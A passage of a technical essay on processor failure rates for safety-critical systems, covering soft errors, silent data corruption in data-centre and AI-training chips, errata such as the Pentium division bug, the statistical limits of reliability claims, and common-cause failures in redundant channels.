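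Finally, the function has to be narrow enough for people to check the requirements by reading them. The CLEARSY board has to prevent an output from having power when it should be off. A metro's automatic pilot has a broader task, and the proof doesn't cover all of it. Dolle notes that the code for inputs, outputs and track data has no detailed B model, and that the proofs assume that the hardware starts the program at regular intervals. If someone enters the wrong position for a stopping point, the computer will give that number a valid code, every signature will match, and the train will stop in the wrong place.

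## Where do hardware failure rates come from, and how far can they be trusted?

The railway code leaves such a wide margin that the processor's failure rate need not be accurate. Most designs have far less margin. The steering controller, for example, would have missed its target if its main processor had failed at 1,000 FIT instead of 500. Engineers take such rates from handbooks, ageing tests, particle-beam tests and service records. The first three work best for ordinary wear and particle strikes, but service records from data centres show that a small share of chips repeatedly compute wrong results without raising an alarm.

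### Handbooks and ovens

A reliability handbook lists a base failure rate for each type of part, which designers multiply by factors for temperature, quality and environment. They can do this before any hardware exists, but the tables summarise data from older parts. The US Department of Defense last revised the best-known handbook, MIL-HDBK-217, in 1995, so any figure it gives for a modern processor is an extrapolation.

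Chip makers can also age chips quickly by running them hot. Many forms of wear speed up with temperature according to the Arrhenius equation, which gives an acceleration factor of

exp[(E/k) × (1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

Temperatures are in kelvin, k is Boltzmann's constant, and the activation energy E describes how strongly heat speeds up the wear. With E at 0.7 electronvolts, a common assumption, a chip at 125 °C ages about 78 times as fast as one at 55 °C.

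Suppose 250 chips run at 125 °C for 1,000 hours and none fails. If the activation energy E is 0.7 eV, this is equivalent to 19 million device-hours at 55 °C, enough for 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 155 FIT (failures per billion device-hours). If E is 0.5 eV instead, the acceleration factor is only 22 and the same test supports a limit of about 535 FIT. The sample is also small enough to miss rare defects. If one chip in a thousand has a hidden defect, there is a 78% chance that none of the 250 has it.

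### Particle beams

Engineers measure transient faults by putting a working chip in a neutron beam far more intense than natural radiation. *Soft Error Rate Test Methodology for Advance Process Nodes Under Neutron Beam* (Gupta, Lo and Callegari, 2024) describes how NVIDIA uses the results to decide how much error-correcting logic a design needs and to give customers failure rates.

Suppose 10¹¹ neutrons pass through each square centimetre of a chip during a test, and the chip makes 100 errors. That is one error for every 10⁹ neutrons per square centimetre. At sea level in New York, about 13 high-energy neutrons cross each square centimetre every hour, so natural radiation would cause an error about once in 77 million hours, or 13 FIT. At an airliner's cruising altitude there are a few hundred times as many neutrons, and the error rate rises in proportion.

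A hundred errors fix the rate to within about 20%, so chance in the count is a minor problem. It is harder to know whether the rate applies to another chip. Narasimham, Montoya and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends and Bias Dependence of SRAM SER from 16-nm to 3-nm*, measured error rates in SRAM, the memory built into processor chips. The rate per bit fell between the 5-nanometre and 3-nanometre manufacturing generations, after rising between the previous two. It also depended exponentially on the supply voltage. The beam can also damage memory cells, making them produce errors that natural radiation would not.

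### From raw upsets to wrong answers

Most particle strikes do no harm. Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits with each word, and the usual version can correct one flipped bit per word and detect two. Many of the remaining errors are masked, meaning they never affect the program's output.

An example chip has 20 MB of memory and 1 MB of flip-flops, the storage cells inside its logic. Arm's *When zero becomes one* puts the raw rate for modern flip-flops below 50 FIT per megabyte, and the example uses 50 for both memory and flip-flops. Two further assumptions are that error correction fixes or reports all but one in 1,000 memory upsets, and that one in ten of the remaining errors reaches the program's output.

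| Part of the chip | Raw rate | After error correction | After masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 1,000 FIT | 1 FIT | 0.1 FIT |
| Flip-flops, with no error correction | 50 FIT | 50 FIT | 5 FIT |
| Total | 1,050 FIT | 51 FIT | 5.1 FIT |

The flip-flops receive less than 5% of the upsets but cause 98% of the silent errors. The result also depends heavily on the masking figure. The same chip would have a rate of 2 FIT with the 4% from the seL4 database test, or 44 FIT with the 87% from the checksum test. If stopping is dangerous, the budget must also include errors that the memory detects but can't correct.

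Engineers can measure masking for a particular program. In *Estimating Silent Data Corruption Rates Using a Two-Level Model*, Hari, Rech and colleagues (2020) first used a neutron beam to find how often strikes corrupt the result of each type of instruction. They then deliberately corrupted instruction results in running programs and counted how often the final output changed. They estimated the silent error rate by multiplying these two measurements, weighting by the program's mix of instructions and scaling by how fast the processor issues them. Either step on its own overestimated the rate.

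These experiments usually inject one fault at a time, but *Evaluating Hardware Reliability in the Presence of Soft Errors* (Xue, 2024) found that two bit flips that are harmless separately can cause a failure together. The memory figure may also get worse, since *Characterizing and Mitigating Soft Errors in GPU DRAM* reports that errors affecting several bits are becoming relatively more common in the memory of GPUs, the processors that train most AI models. Stronger error-correcting codes could cut the risk of silent corruption there by up to five orders of magnitude.

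### What service records count

Records from equipment in service include failures from causes that nobody thought to test for. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, studied 855 days of error logs from a research computer with 1,168 GPUs. They found that GPU memory went more than 30 times as long between errors as the rest of the GPU hardware, partly because the memory corrects single-bit errors without logging them.

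Faulty hardware often repeats the same message, so Cui and colleagues counted identical messages from one GPU as a single error if they came within five seconds of each other. Without such a rule, one bad GPU could dominate the results. One memory error persisted for 17 days because nobody was monitoring for it.

Logs like these contain only the errors the hardware detected. To find silent data corruption, meaning wrong results without any error signal, operators have to check the results.

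### Chips that pass the factory tests

Google noticed processors silently corrupting data in 2016 or 2017. Meta later tested hundreds of thousands of machines and found hundreds of such processors, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). The fullest figures come from Google. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) studied "test escapes" there, which are chips with manufacturing defects that factory tests miss.

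About 0.5% of Google's chips proved over their lifetime to be test escapes (defective chips that passed manufacturing tests), at least ten times the industry's target of 0.01% to 0.05%. About 0.1% of all chips silently corrupted data, and this share ranged from 0.03% to 0.19% across 11 computing platforms, with no clear improvement in newer generations. Mitra and colleagues treat these as minimum figures because their tests can't find every defective chip.

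When Google tested processors it knew to be defective, the median was 820,000 wrong outputs per billion chip-hours of checking, or one every 1,200 hours. For defective AI accelerators, checks inside real training runs found a median of 916,000, or one every 1,100 hours. The silent error rate of a defective processor is therefore about 160,000 times the 5.1 FIT of the healthy chip in the table.

Factory tests miss these chips partly because makers can rarely afford more than a few minutes of testing per chip. Faults may also appear only under particular conditions, which Meta (2025) says can depend on the data being processed and on the device's voltage, frequency, temperature and age. It notes that some devices begin to fail only after months of use. Even a known bad chip can be hard to diagnose. Google sent a selection of suspect chips back to their makers, who couldn't reproduce the fault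 in 36% of them. Some of those may have been healthy or had design errors instead of manufacturing defects.

### Silent errors in AI training

Training a large AI model keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks, which makes rare faults visible. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) cites two early reports. Meta attributed six interruptions to silent corruption during 54 days of training its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 GPUs, and Google estimated one such event every week or two while training Gemini.

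Two 2026 studies from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, give more detail. In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran a checking system during 35 million GPU-hours of training. Where training already computed the same value twice, the system compared the two results. Elsewhere, it used checksums to find suspicious calculations, then repeated them. It found 18 incidents, only three of which caused a visible failure in the training run.

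| Operator | What counts as an event | Average rate per chip |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Wrong output from a processor, if 0.1% are defective and all err at the median rate | 820 FIT |
| Meta | Interruption traced to silent corruption | 290 FIT |
| ByteDance | Confirmed incident | 510 FIT |

The rates are close to each other and to the 1,000 FIT that Rushby gives for hardware failures in general. The agreement is partly luck, because one incident can include many wrong outputs and one interruption can follow many unnoticed errors.

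The average also doesn't show which devices cause the errors. ByteDance's 18 incidents all came from 13 GPUs, and each fault recurred on the same device. One GPU passed every test after a reboot, then failed again a month later. Lei and colleagues also ran the GPU maker's diagnostic tests on eight GPUs with known faults, and the tests identified two of the eight GPUs as faulty. All eight had passed an earlier round of screening, so the tests would probably do better on an unscreened batch.

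Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, examined 23 defective GPUs. When they repeated the calculation that had exposed a fault, some GPUs gave a wrong answer every time and others once in 100 million attempts. The fault could depend on the operation, the number format and the size of the input numbers. Memory error counts, clock speed and temperature did not predict the faults.

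Only a quarter of the faults appeared in testing before the GPUs entered service. Another quarter appeared in the first two months and 40% after about a year. Once a GPU began making errors, its error rate usually rose. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to gradual wear, citing an analysis by the GPU maker that points to changing electrical resistance. Mitra and colleagues also report chips becoming faulty in service, but attribute this to manufacturing defects that worsen early in life, well before they would expect normal ageing. Both explanations cast doubt on the flat part of the bathtub curve, the source of most published failure rates. The ByteDance percentages come from few GPUs at a single company, so they may not hold elsewhere.

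### What the corrupted values look like

Many fault models assume that a hardware fault flips one bit. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a detailed simulation of a data-centre GPU. Each test fixed one point in the GPU's circuits permanently at 0 or 1, ran one of 63 small programs, and compared the output with that of a fault-free run. More than three million hours of simulator time produced about 25,000 cases of silent corruption, containing 600 million wrong values.

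About 51% of the wrong values were zeros, and 1% were infinities or "not a number" codes, which training software often checks for. The other 48% were ordinary numbers with flipped bits. Fewer than 40% of these had just one flipped bit, so single-bit flips made up less than a fifth of all the wrong values. Reports on ordinary processors had put the single-bit share of flips at 72% to 98%.

The number of zeros is partly due to the output memory starting at zero, so that a fault that cancelled an operation left a zero behind. The study also covers only permanent faults of one simple type in one GPU design, and particle strikes may well produce a different pattern. But Google and ByteDance keep finding permanent defects, and a proof that a system tolerates any single flipped bit would not cover most of the wrong values in this study.

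Error-correcting memory doesn't catch a wrong product from a faulty multiplier, because it stores that product with valid check bits. A simple arithmetic code, which multiplies every value by a constant A, would accept an erroneous zero, because zero is a multiple of any A. The railway processor's signatures would reject the zero, because its remainder would be zero instead of the predicted value.

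### Budgeting for repeat offenders

The exponential model assumes every chip has the same constant failure rate. Suppose instead that one chip in 1,000 is defective and makes 820,000 errors per billion hours (FIT), while the others make 5.1. The average is 825 FIT, but a model that gives every chip this rate makes bad predictions.

| | Every chip at 825 FIT | One defective chip in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
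| Share of chips with an error in 10,000 hours | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| Chance that a chip that has just made an error makes another within 1,000 hours | 0.08% | 56% |

The second row matters most for how engineers respond to an error. In the mixed population, a chip that has just made a silent error has a 820/825 (99.4%) probability of being defective, so the operator should take it out of service. If all chips were alike, an unexplained error would probably be caused by a particle strike, and restarting the program would be reasonable.

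A budget should therefore have separate entries for defective chips and for transient faults in healthy ones. Let q be the probability that a chip is defective when it enters service or becomes defective during its use, and let λ be the rate of harmful transient faults in a healthy chip. By the union bound,

P(wrong output by time t) ≤ q + λt

The first term works like the probability of imperfection for software, except that each chip has its own defects, so a fleet doesn't fail all at once. With q at 0.001 and λ at 5.1 FIT, the bound for 10,000 hours is 0.00105, and defective chips account for 95% of it. The bound is hardly pessimistic over that time, because a typical defective chip is almost certain to make an error. On a ten-hour flight, a defective chip with the median error rate in Google's tests has only a 0.8% chance of making one. Multiplying q by that chance would lower the first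 term from 10⁻³ to about 8 × 10⁻⁶, but half of the defective chips tested had higher error rates, and a different program might trigger a defect far more often.

The risk of having a defective chip also depends on how many chips a system uses. If one chip in a thousand is defective, a controller with one processor has a 99.9% chance of avoiding a defective one. A training cluster with 16,000 chips will have about 16 defective ones on average, so its operators have to plan for wrong results.

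Operators can lower q by testing chips before use, retesting them regularly and checking results during operation. ByteDance's checks slowed training by only 0.86%. The company recorded 13 GPU incidents in the first half of the study and five in the second, after engineers had removed the faulty GPUs. The drop is encouraging, though chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in ten.

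Google's 0.1% is a reasonable starting value for data-centre chips, but makers of cars and aircraft use different parts and tests and need their own figure. To be 95% confident that q is below 10⁻⁴, they would have to follow about 30,000 chips throughout their working lives without finding a defective one. For 10⁻⁶, they would need three million chips and checks that can catch a chip that errs once in 100 million attempts.

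## Can design errors in a processor be given a failure rate?

Unlike a manufacturing defect, a design error is in every chip of a given version, so replacing the chip with another of that version doesn't help. How often the error does harm depends on how often a program triggers it, so an hourly rate for a design error is specific to a chip and a workload.

### The Pentium division bug

Intel released the Pentium in 1993 with a faster method of division. Earlier Intel chips worked out a quotient one binary digit at a time. The Pentium produced two at a time by looking up a quotient digit between −2 and 2 in a table of 2,048 entries at each step. Later steps can correct a digit that is slightly wrong, but they can't correct a 0 that should have been a 2.

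Five entries had that mistake, which Intel blamed on a script that had left them out. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024) reconstructs the table from the transistors on the chip and reports 16 missing entries, 11 of them harmless. It traces all 16 omissions to a mathematical mistake in the table's definition.

Intel's testers found the Pentium's division bug in May 1994. The company quietly corrected the circuit, but thought the problem too trivial to count as an erratum. In October a mathematics professor named Nicely noticed that three Pentium computers got 1/824,633,702,441 wrong, while older machines got it right. After weeks of bad publicity Intel agreed to replace the chips, at a cost of $475 million.

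During the dispute, Intel and IBM published very different estimates of how often a user would get a wrong answer. Intel's analysis was a white paper by Sharangpani and Barton (1994), *Statistical analysis of floating point flaw in the Pentium processor*. According to IBM Research (1994), Intel assumed that all binary patterns were equally likely and concluded that one division in 9 billion would go wrong. A spreadsheet user doing 1,000 divisions a day would then see an error about once in 9 million days.

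IBM objected that people don't divide random binary patterns. A divisor is risky if its binary digits start with one of five patterns and continue with a long string of 1s. Ordinary decimal arithmetic often produces such numbers. For example, a computer calculates 4.1 − 1.1 as slightly less than 3, because neither number has an exact binary form. In binary, the result is 1.0111 followed by more 1s, times two. If all patterns were equally likely, about one divisor in 14 billion would have 32 such 1s. When IBM added and subtracted small dollar amounts at random, 188 of 100,000 results had them.

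IBM estimated that one divisor in 1,000 was risky and that one numerator in 100,000 would cause an error with such a divisor, so one division in 100 million would be wrong. It also assumed that a user calculates for 15 minutes a day at nearly 5,000 divisions a second, which comes to 4.2 million divisions a day. On these figures, the user would get a wrong answer every 24 days.

The estimates differ by a factor of about 375,000. The table separates the two disagreements that cause this difference and converts each result into failures per billion hours of calendar time.

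| Chance of error per division | Divisions per day | Time between errors | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 9 billion (Intel) | 1,000 (Intel) | 25,000 years | 4.6 FIT |
| 1 in 100 million (IBM) | 1,000 (Intel) | 270 years | 420 FIT |
| 1 in 9 billion (Intel) | 4.2 million (IBM) | 5.9 years | 19,000 FIT |
| 1 in 100 million (IBM) | 4.2 million (IBM) | 24 days | 1.7 million FIT |

The choice of numbers accounts for a factor of 90, and the amount of calculation for a factor of 4,200. Intel's assumption about the numbers was clearly the weaker one, but IBM's assumption of heavy daily calculation may not have fit many users either. Intel's estimate makes the bug about as serious as the particle strikes (5.1 FIT) in the healthy chip considered earlier, while IBM's makes it twice as bad as the typical defective processor in Google's tests.

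Even the Pentium bug's error rate per division varies with the application. Stanford University's *Error rate of Pentium bug varies widely with application* reports a study by the computer scientist Vaughan Pratt, who estimated rates from one in 40 billion for perfectly random numbers to one in a few thousand for the most vulnerable applications.

### What the errata lists contain

Design errors are common in processors, although the Pentium's received unusual publicity. Sarangi, Narayanasamy and colleagues (2007) wrote that almost every modern processor has tens or even hundreds of design errors that the maker discovers after shipping it. *RemembERR*, a database of published errata in Intel Core and AMD processors from 2008 to 2022, started with 2,563 entries. Many described the same error in different products, and removing duplicates left 1,128, of which 743 were from Intel and 385 from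 AMD.

About half of the errata (49%) need at least two different kinds of trigger. The most frequent triggers are writes to configuration registers, changes between power states, and throttling to save power. More than two thirds of the errata occur inside virtual machines or require a special mode that firmware uses. Their effects range from wrong register values to a complete hang. The makers suggest no workaround for 36% of the Intel errata and 28% of the AMD ones, and some errors persisted through 11 processor generations. *ISAAC* (2025), which proposes faster ways of testing processors, notes that errata often involve sequences of events that engineers didn't test thoroughly before manufacture.

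The list for Intel's 12th-generation Core processors, last updated by Intel (2025) in August of that year, shows how slowly errors come to light.

| Period | Errata added |
|---|---|
| First list, October 2021 | 24 |
| Rest of 2021 | 2 |
| 2022 | 23 |
| 2023 | 18 |
| 2024 | 13 |
| January to August 2025 | 2 |

Intel later withdrew three of the 82 errata. Of the other 79, it has fixed 18 in hardware, firmware or software and has no plans to fix 61. Most of the 79 would matter little to a safety function, because they concern things like performance counters, debugging aids and USB ports, but a few are alarming. In September 2023, nearly two years after the first list, Intel added an erratum in which one part of the processor may read old data after another part has stored a new value. In May 2024 it added one in which a read that straddles two blocks of fast memory may return wrong data. Intel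 had seen these two errors only in artificial tests and has fixed them.

Newer processor designs also have errors from the start. Intel (2026) first published the errata list for its Core Series 3 processors in April 2026, with 33 entries. By July the list had 37, and Intel plans no fix for 36 of them. One of the added errata, about lost debugging signals, has the same title as an entry on the 12th-generation list from 2021.

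### Errors that depend on the build

In 2025 Linux developers learned of a fault in AMD's Zen 5 processors. An instruction that supplies random numbers, which programs use to make cryptographic keys, sometimes returned zero while signalling success. The fault affects the 16-bit and 32-bit forms of the instruction but not the 64-bit form, so one program can be exposed to it while another that does the same job is not.

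A compiler can make that difference without the programmer knowing. For about a year, the Firefox browser crashed on some of Intel's 13th- and 14th-generation processors. *Zlib-Rs in Firefox* traces the crashes to a function that only stores three bytes in a row. The compiler had turned one of the stores into an instruction that copies the second-lowest byte of a register. In May 2026, Mozilla, Firefox's developer, shipped a version that avoids this instruction. The cause is in dispute. A reader commenting on Tom's Hardware's *After a year, Firefox finally stops crashing on Intel's Raptor Lake CPUs* calls the evidence of widespread degradation circumstantial, and suggests that the chips may be wrongly made or Firefox's code incompatible with them. The workaround doesn't rule out degradation, since a worn circuit could also fail on only one instruction. The cause matters for a risk budget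 because only a design error would affect every chip.

In an earlier, clearer case, Mozilla engineers saw Firefox crashes on one Intel processor model jump in the week after a new release. The crashes happened only in functions whose memory addresses ended in one of four patterns, and the engineers stopped them by moving functions to other addresses. The source code of those functions, and any proof about it, could stay the same while the failure rate rose from negligible to noticeable.

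### The case against a number

At a failure rate of λ per hour, the chance of running for t hours without a failure is e^(−λt), which falls to 5% when λt is about 3. So 3/λ failure-free hours give 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than λ. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, give the same rule for a rate of 10⁻ˣ per hour, which takes 3 × 10ˣ failure-free hours to support with 95% confidence, or 4.6 × 10ˣ with 99%. At the 10⁻⁹ per hour used in aviation, 95% confidence takes three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years on one computer.

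Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that no statistical method can feasibly show that life-critical software is reliable enough. If a system just met a target failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission, a test of 10,000 copies would run for an average of 114 years before the first failure. Fixing bugs as they appear would also take too long. In one experimental program, removing six bugs cut the failure rate from nearly every input to about one in 1,300. To meet the target, a controller that processes ten inputs a second would need fewer than three failures in 10¹⁵ inputs. If the improvement continued at the same pace, the program would reach that rate after 23 bugs were removed, but finding the 23rd alone would take 340,000 years.

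Littlewood and Strigini's argument in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) concerns software, but it also applies to a processor's logic, which has its faults from the start. They say that building a complex function in hardware instead is usually no solution. They also explain that reliability improves more slowly as testing continues, because faults that show themselves often get fixed first, which leaves the rare ones. In test data from a command and control system, 12 times as much testing made the average time between failures less than four times as long. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Each of those faults has a rate of 23 FIT, more than twice the total that the strictest automotive level allows for random hardware faults.

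The hours that a popular processor has already run don't meet Ladkin and Littlewood's conditions for estimating a failure rate from past use, even though a million office computers running eight hours a day log nearly three billion hours in a year. The future inputs must have the same distribution as the past ones, and someone must have detected every failure. They describe software whose developers insisted that it didn't depend on satellite navigation signals. It stopped working properly soon after the assessors switched on a jammer, and no amount of running time without a jammer would have revealed the dependence.

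Office computers fail the second condition too. By IBM's figures, 100,000 Pentium users would together have had about 4,000 wrong divisions a day, yet the chip was on sale for about a year before the bug became public. IBM's rate may have been too high for typical users. People could also easily have missed the errors, which began at the fifth significant digit or later.

### The case for a number

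These objections rule out a single failure rate for a processor's design. They are weaker against a bound for one fixed program, on one version of a chip, with fixed settings. The bound has two parts, for known and unknown errors:

P(harm from a design error) ≤ P(a known error does harm) + P(an unknown error does harm)

Engineers can sometimes make the first term zero. In one erratum on Intel's 12th-generation list, the processor saves a wrong value only when a program uses certain instructions in one of two old operating modes. A program that never enters those modes can't trigger the error, and a tool can check this in the machine code. Where an error needs several triggers together, blocking any one of them prevents it. A controller can often run without virtual machines and power saving, which removes some of the most common triggers.

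Users can check a program for the conditions that trigger a design error only if the maker explains them. Intel attributes the erratum about reading old data to "complex microarchitectural conditions", which nobody outside the company can look for in a program. Users then depend on Intel's fix. A fix also changes the processor, so operating hours logged before it are weaker evidence about how the processor will behave afterward.

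Testing for unknown errors can be more practical than Butler and Finelli's main result suggests if the system rarely has to act. They calculate that a system that receives one input a day, and can be tested in a tenth of a second per input, needs about 1.3 years of testing to demonstrate a failure-rate target that would take more than a million years for a flight controller. An emergency shutdown system might come close to these conditions, but the tests would still have to resemble real emergencies, including whatever state the processor has reached after months of waiting.

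Conservative Bayesian methods combine a service record with a prior belief that the system has no fault. Ladkin and Littlewood cite work of this kind by Strigini and Povyakalo. The belief can't be that the processor is perfect, since almost none are. Let θ instead be the probability that it contains no unknown design error that this program could trigger with dangerous results. (So 1 − θ is a probability of imperfection, limited to one use.) If there is such an error, it causes failures at some unknown rate λ. After T hours without failure, the chance of a failure in the next t hours is

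(1 − θ) × e^(−λT) × (1 − e^(−λt)) / [θ + (1 − θ) × e^(−λT)]

A very high λ would almost certainly have shown itself already, and a very low one is unlikely to do harm soon. The worst value lies in between, near 1/T when t is short. Whatever λ is, the chance of failure is at most

((1 − θ)/θ) × t/(2.718 × T)

With θ at 0.9 and ten million hours of relevant, failure-free service, the chance of failure on a ten-hour flight is at most about 4 × 10⁻⁸, or 4 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. Supporting that hourly rate at 95% confidence from the service record alone would take 750 million hours. The two figures aren't quite equivalent, because the first averages over an assessor's beliefs and the second is a confidence limit. Lowering θ to 0.5 raises the bound ninefold, so the assessor doesn't need to be nearly certain.

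The method is much weaker over long periods. If the fleet is going to fly another ten million hours, the same assessor can show only that the chance of a failure in that time is at most about 3%. The service record must also meet Ladkin and Littlewood's conditions. If it does, an assessor can defend a failure probability for the next flight. For a new processor, or an old one running a new program, T is close to zero and the result depends almost entirely on θ.

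### How aviation accepts commercial processors

Aviation authorities don't ask for a failure rate for design errors in a processor. In AMC 20-152A, its guidance on complex chips, EASA asks applicants to review the manufacturer's errata, decide which ones matter for the intended use, and verify a mitigation for each of those. Applicants also define which functions of the chip they use, check that those functions work in the equipment, and track changes the manufacturer makes. For the two highest assurance levels, they must protect critical configuration settings against accidental change. The software tests that DO-178C requires on the real computer also exercise the processor, at least for the programs that will run on it in flight. Some aircraft run processors of different designs side by side so that one erratum can't affect every channel.

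This is a careful version of the known-error term, and it relies on experience for the unknown-error term. It gives designers a good reason to choose a processor that has been on sale for years. Someone who adopted Intel's 12th-generation design at launch would have had 58 later additions to review by August 2025, compared with two for someone who waited until the start of that year. Some of the decline in additions may be because fewer people were still looking for errors.

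### What a proof of the processor design removes and leaves

Formal verification can address unknown errors by proving that a circuit design follows its instruction-set specification for every program, so it needs no estimate of the workload. An attempt to prove that the Pentium's division always returned an accurate quotient would have failed at the five bad table entries, however rarely programs used them.

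*Comprehensive Formal Verification of Observational Correctness for the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor* (2025) describes how researchers formally verified a small processor with built-in limits on which memory a program may use. They found around 30 bugs, nearly all in the security features added to an existing core. Some were minor inconsistencies, while others would have let an attacker gain access that the hardware should deny. The researchers doubt that other methods would have caught many of the subtler bugs, which appear only when several instructions interact. They also note that the design was still immature and that intensive simulation would have found some of the others.

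Such a proof covers only the logic of the part researchers have modelled. It doesn't catch mistakes in the instruction-set specification or errors in surrounding circuits such as memory and USB controllers. Commercial processors have far more of these circuits than a small core does. The proof also treats every signal as a clean 0 or 1, but some errata involve signals that fall short of this. Intel's lists include one processor that may fail to wake from sleep because of electrical noise on its clock, and another that may hang when it wakes below 5 °C with one supply voltage low. To estimate how often the second failure would happen, an assessor would need to know how cold the equipment gets as well as what software it runs.

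## How often do redundant channels fail together?

An erratum in a flight computer would do less harm if a second computer could take over. Suppose that either of two such channels can do the job alone and that each fails on one demand in 10,000. If their failures are independent, both fail on one demand in 100 million:

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸

Multiplying the two channels' failure probabilities gives the wrong answer if a single cause can disable both, as with the overheating computers considered earlier. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The calculation is tempting because random testing can support a figure of about 10⁻⁴ for each channel, but nothing close to 10⁻⁸ for the pair.

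The beta-factor model divides each channel's failures into two groups. A fraction β comes from causes that the channels share, and the rest are independent. If each channel fails with probability p, then

P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With β at 2%, the shared term is 2 × 10⁻⁶ and the independent term is about 10⁻⁸. The pair is therefore about 200 times as likely to fail as it would be if the channels failed independently.

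Adding identical channels barely changes how often they all fail together. PTC's *Beta Factor Model* explains that the basic model assumes a shared cause disables every channel in the group.

| Identical channels, any one of which is enough | All failures independent | 2% of failures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ |
| 2 | 10⁻⁸ | 2.01 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻¹² | 2.00 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 4 | 10⁻¹⁶ | 2.00 × 10⁻⁶ |

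The second channel makes the system 50 times more reliable, while the third improves it by about half a percent. In more detailed models, a shared cause can disable only some of the channels, so a third channel helps somewhat more.

### Choosing the shared fraction

The general safety standard IEC 61508 gives β as 0.5% to 5% for programmable electronics and 1% to 10% for field equipment, according to exida's *The Importance of Considering Common Cause with Redundant Systems*. For the two channels above, the range for electronics gives a joint failure figure between 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 5 × 10⁻⁶. Engineers choose a value by answering 37 questions about the system's defences, and the points for each answer are based on engineering judgement.

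O'Reilly's *Appendix 10. Scoring Criteria for BETAPLUS Common Cause Model* reproduces part of the checklist for a related method. In one column of the score sheet, channels on separate circuit boards earn up to 85 points, those in separate racks 90, and those in separate rooms or buildings 95. Where fire is a concern, a separate building might deserve far more than ten points over separate circuit boards.

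Field data suggest that the usual values are too low. For *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (2015), Hauge, Hoem and colleagues reviewed about 12,000 maintenance records from six Norwegian oil and gas installations. They counted the dangerous failures that stayed hidden until a test or a real demand, and how many of these occurred in common-cause events.

| Equipment | Hidden dangerous failures | In common-cause events | β in earlier handbook | β they suggest |
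|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown valves | 279 | 68 | 5% | 12% |
| Fire dampers | 44 | 23 | 5% | 20% |
| Gas detectors | 74 | 20 | 7% | 15% |
| Process transmitters | 112 | 32 | 6% | 15% |

The suggested values are lower than the raw shares. This makes sense because β applies to a particular pair of components, and an event that disables several valves on a platform may leave one of the pair working. The results also varied widely between installations, some of which had no common-cause events for certain equipment.

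Hauge and colleagues left out the computers that control this equipment because the sites didn't label the computers' parts separately and recorded too few failures. The study therefore gives no β value for processors. It shows only that judgement was too optimistic about other equipment in the same systems.

Even counting common cause failures is difficult. During a fire on one installation, several shutdown valves that shared a hydraulic power unit closed too slowly, probably because a recent overhaul had left air in the unit's lines. Hauge and colleagues say that engineers should ideally model such a unit as a separate part instead of including it in β. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, note that common cause failure still has no generally accepted definition after almost five decades of analysis. One definition from the nuclear industry includes components that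 fail within a short time of each other from a shared cause, while IEC 61508 counts only concurrent failures that make the whole system fail. Two analysts could therefore get different values of β from the same records.

Nuclear engineers can draw on an international database of common-cause failures, but British practice also limits the reliability they may claim. ONR's *Redundancy, Diversity, Segregation and Layout of Structures, Systems and Components* (2023), guidance from the UK nuclear regulator, says that adding redundancy doesn't raise the reliability claim indefinitely, and that a safety case should apply and justify a common-cause cut-off. Under the limit used in the Sizewell example, a safety case could claim no better than 10⁻⁵ for the two channels above, even though the beta-factor model gives 2 × 10⁻⁶.

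### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Identical channels share every design fault, so β is close to 1 for those faults. N-version programming is meant to avoid shared faults by having several teams write separate programs to the same specification. The programs run side by side and vote on the output.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from simulated radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a well-tested reference program. A version failed on an input if any of its 241 outputs differed.

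Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of inputs. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have been expected to fail together on about 126 inputs, but they did so on 1,255. On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

In one pair of programs, from different universities, one program failed on 2,297 inputs and the other on 936. If their failures were independent, both would have failed on about two of the same inputs, but they did so on 325. Some of the shared mistakes were subtle, such as when several students checked whether three points lie on a line by testing for an angle of 0 degrees at one of the points, but forgot that 180 degrees also counts.

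Algirdas Avižienis, who had helped devise N-version programming, and three former students criticised the experiment's "casual programming process", small scale and testing. They also cited their own study at the University of California, Los Angeles, in which there was only one pair of identical faults among the 82 removed before acceptance.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that programs can fail on the same input without having identical faults, and that the Los Angeles study had never tested whether programs fail independently. That study's 64-page specification also prescribed algorithms, which left less room for the programs to differ. A later NASA study of 20 programs from four universities, which one of the critics had worked on, also rejected independence.

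That replication makes the basic finding hard to dismiss. The size of the effect is less certain, because all these experiments used students. Knight and Leveson said their result might not extend to other programs and didn't show that N-version programming is useless.

Voting did reduce failures, by a factor of about 17. A single program failed on average 700 times in a million, and a group of three failed about 40 times. If programs with the same failure rates had failed independently, a group of three would have failed only about once in a million.

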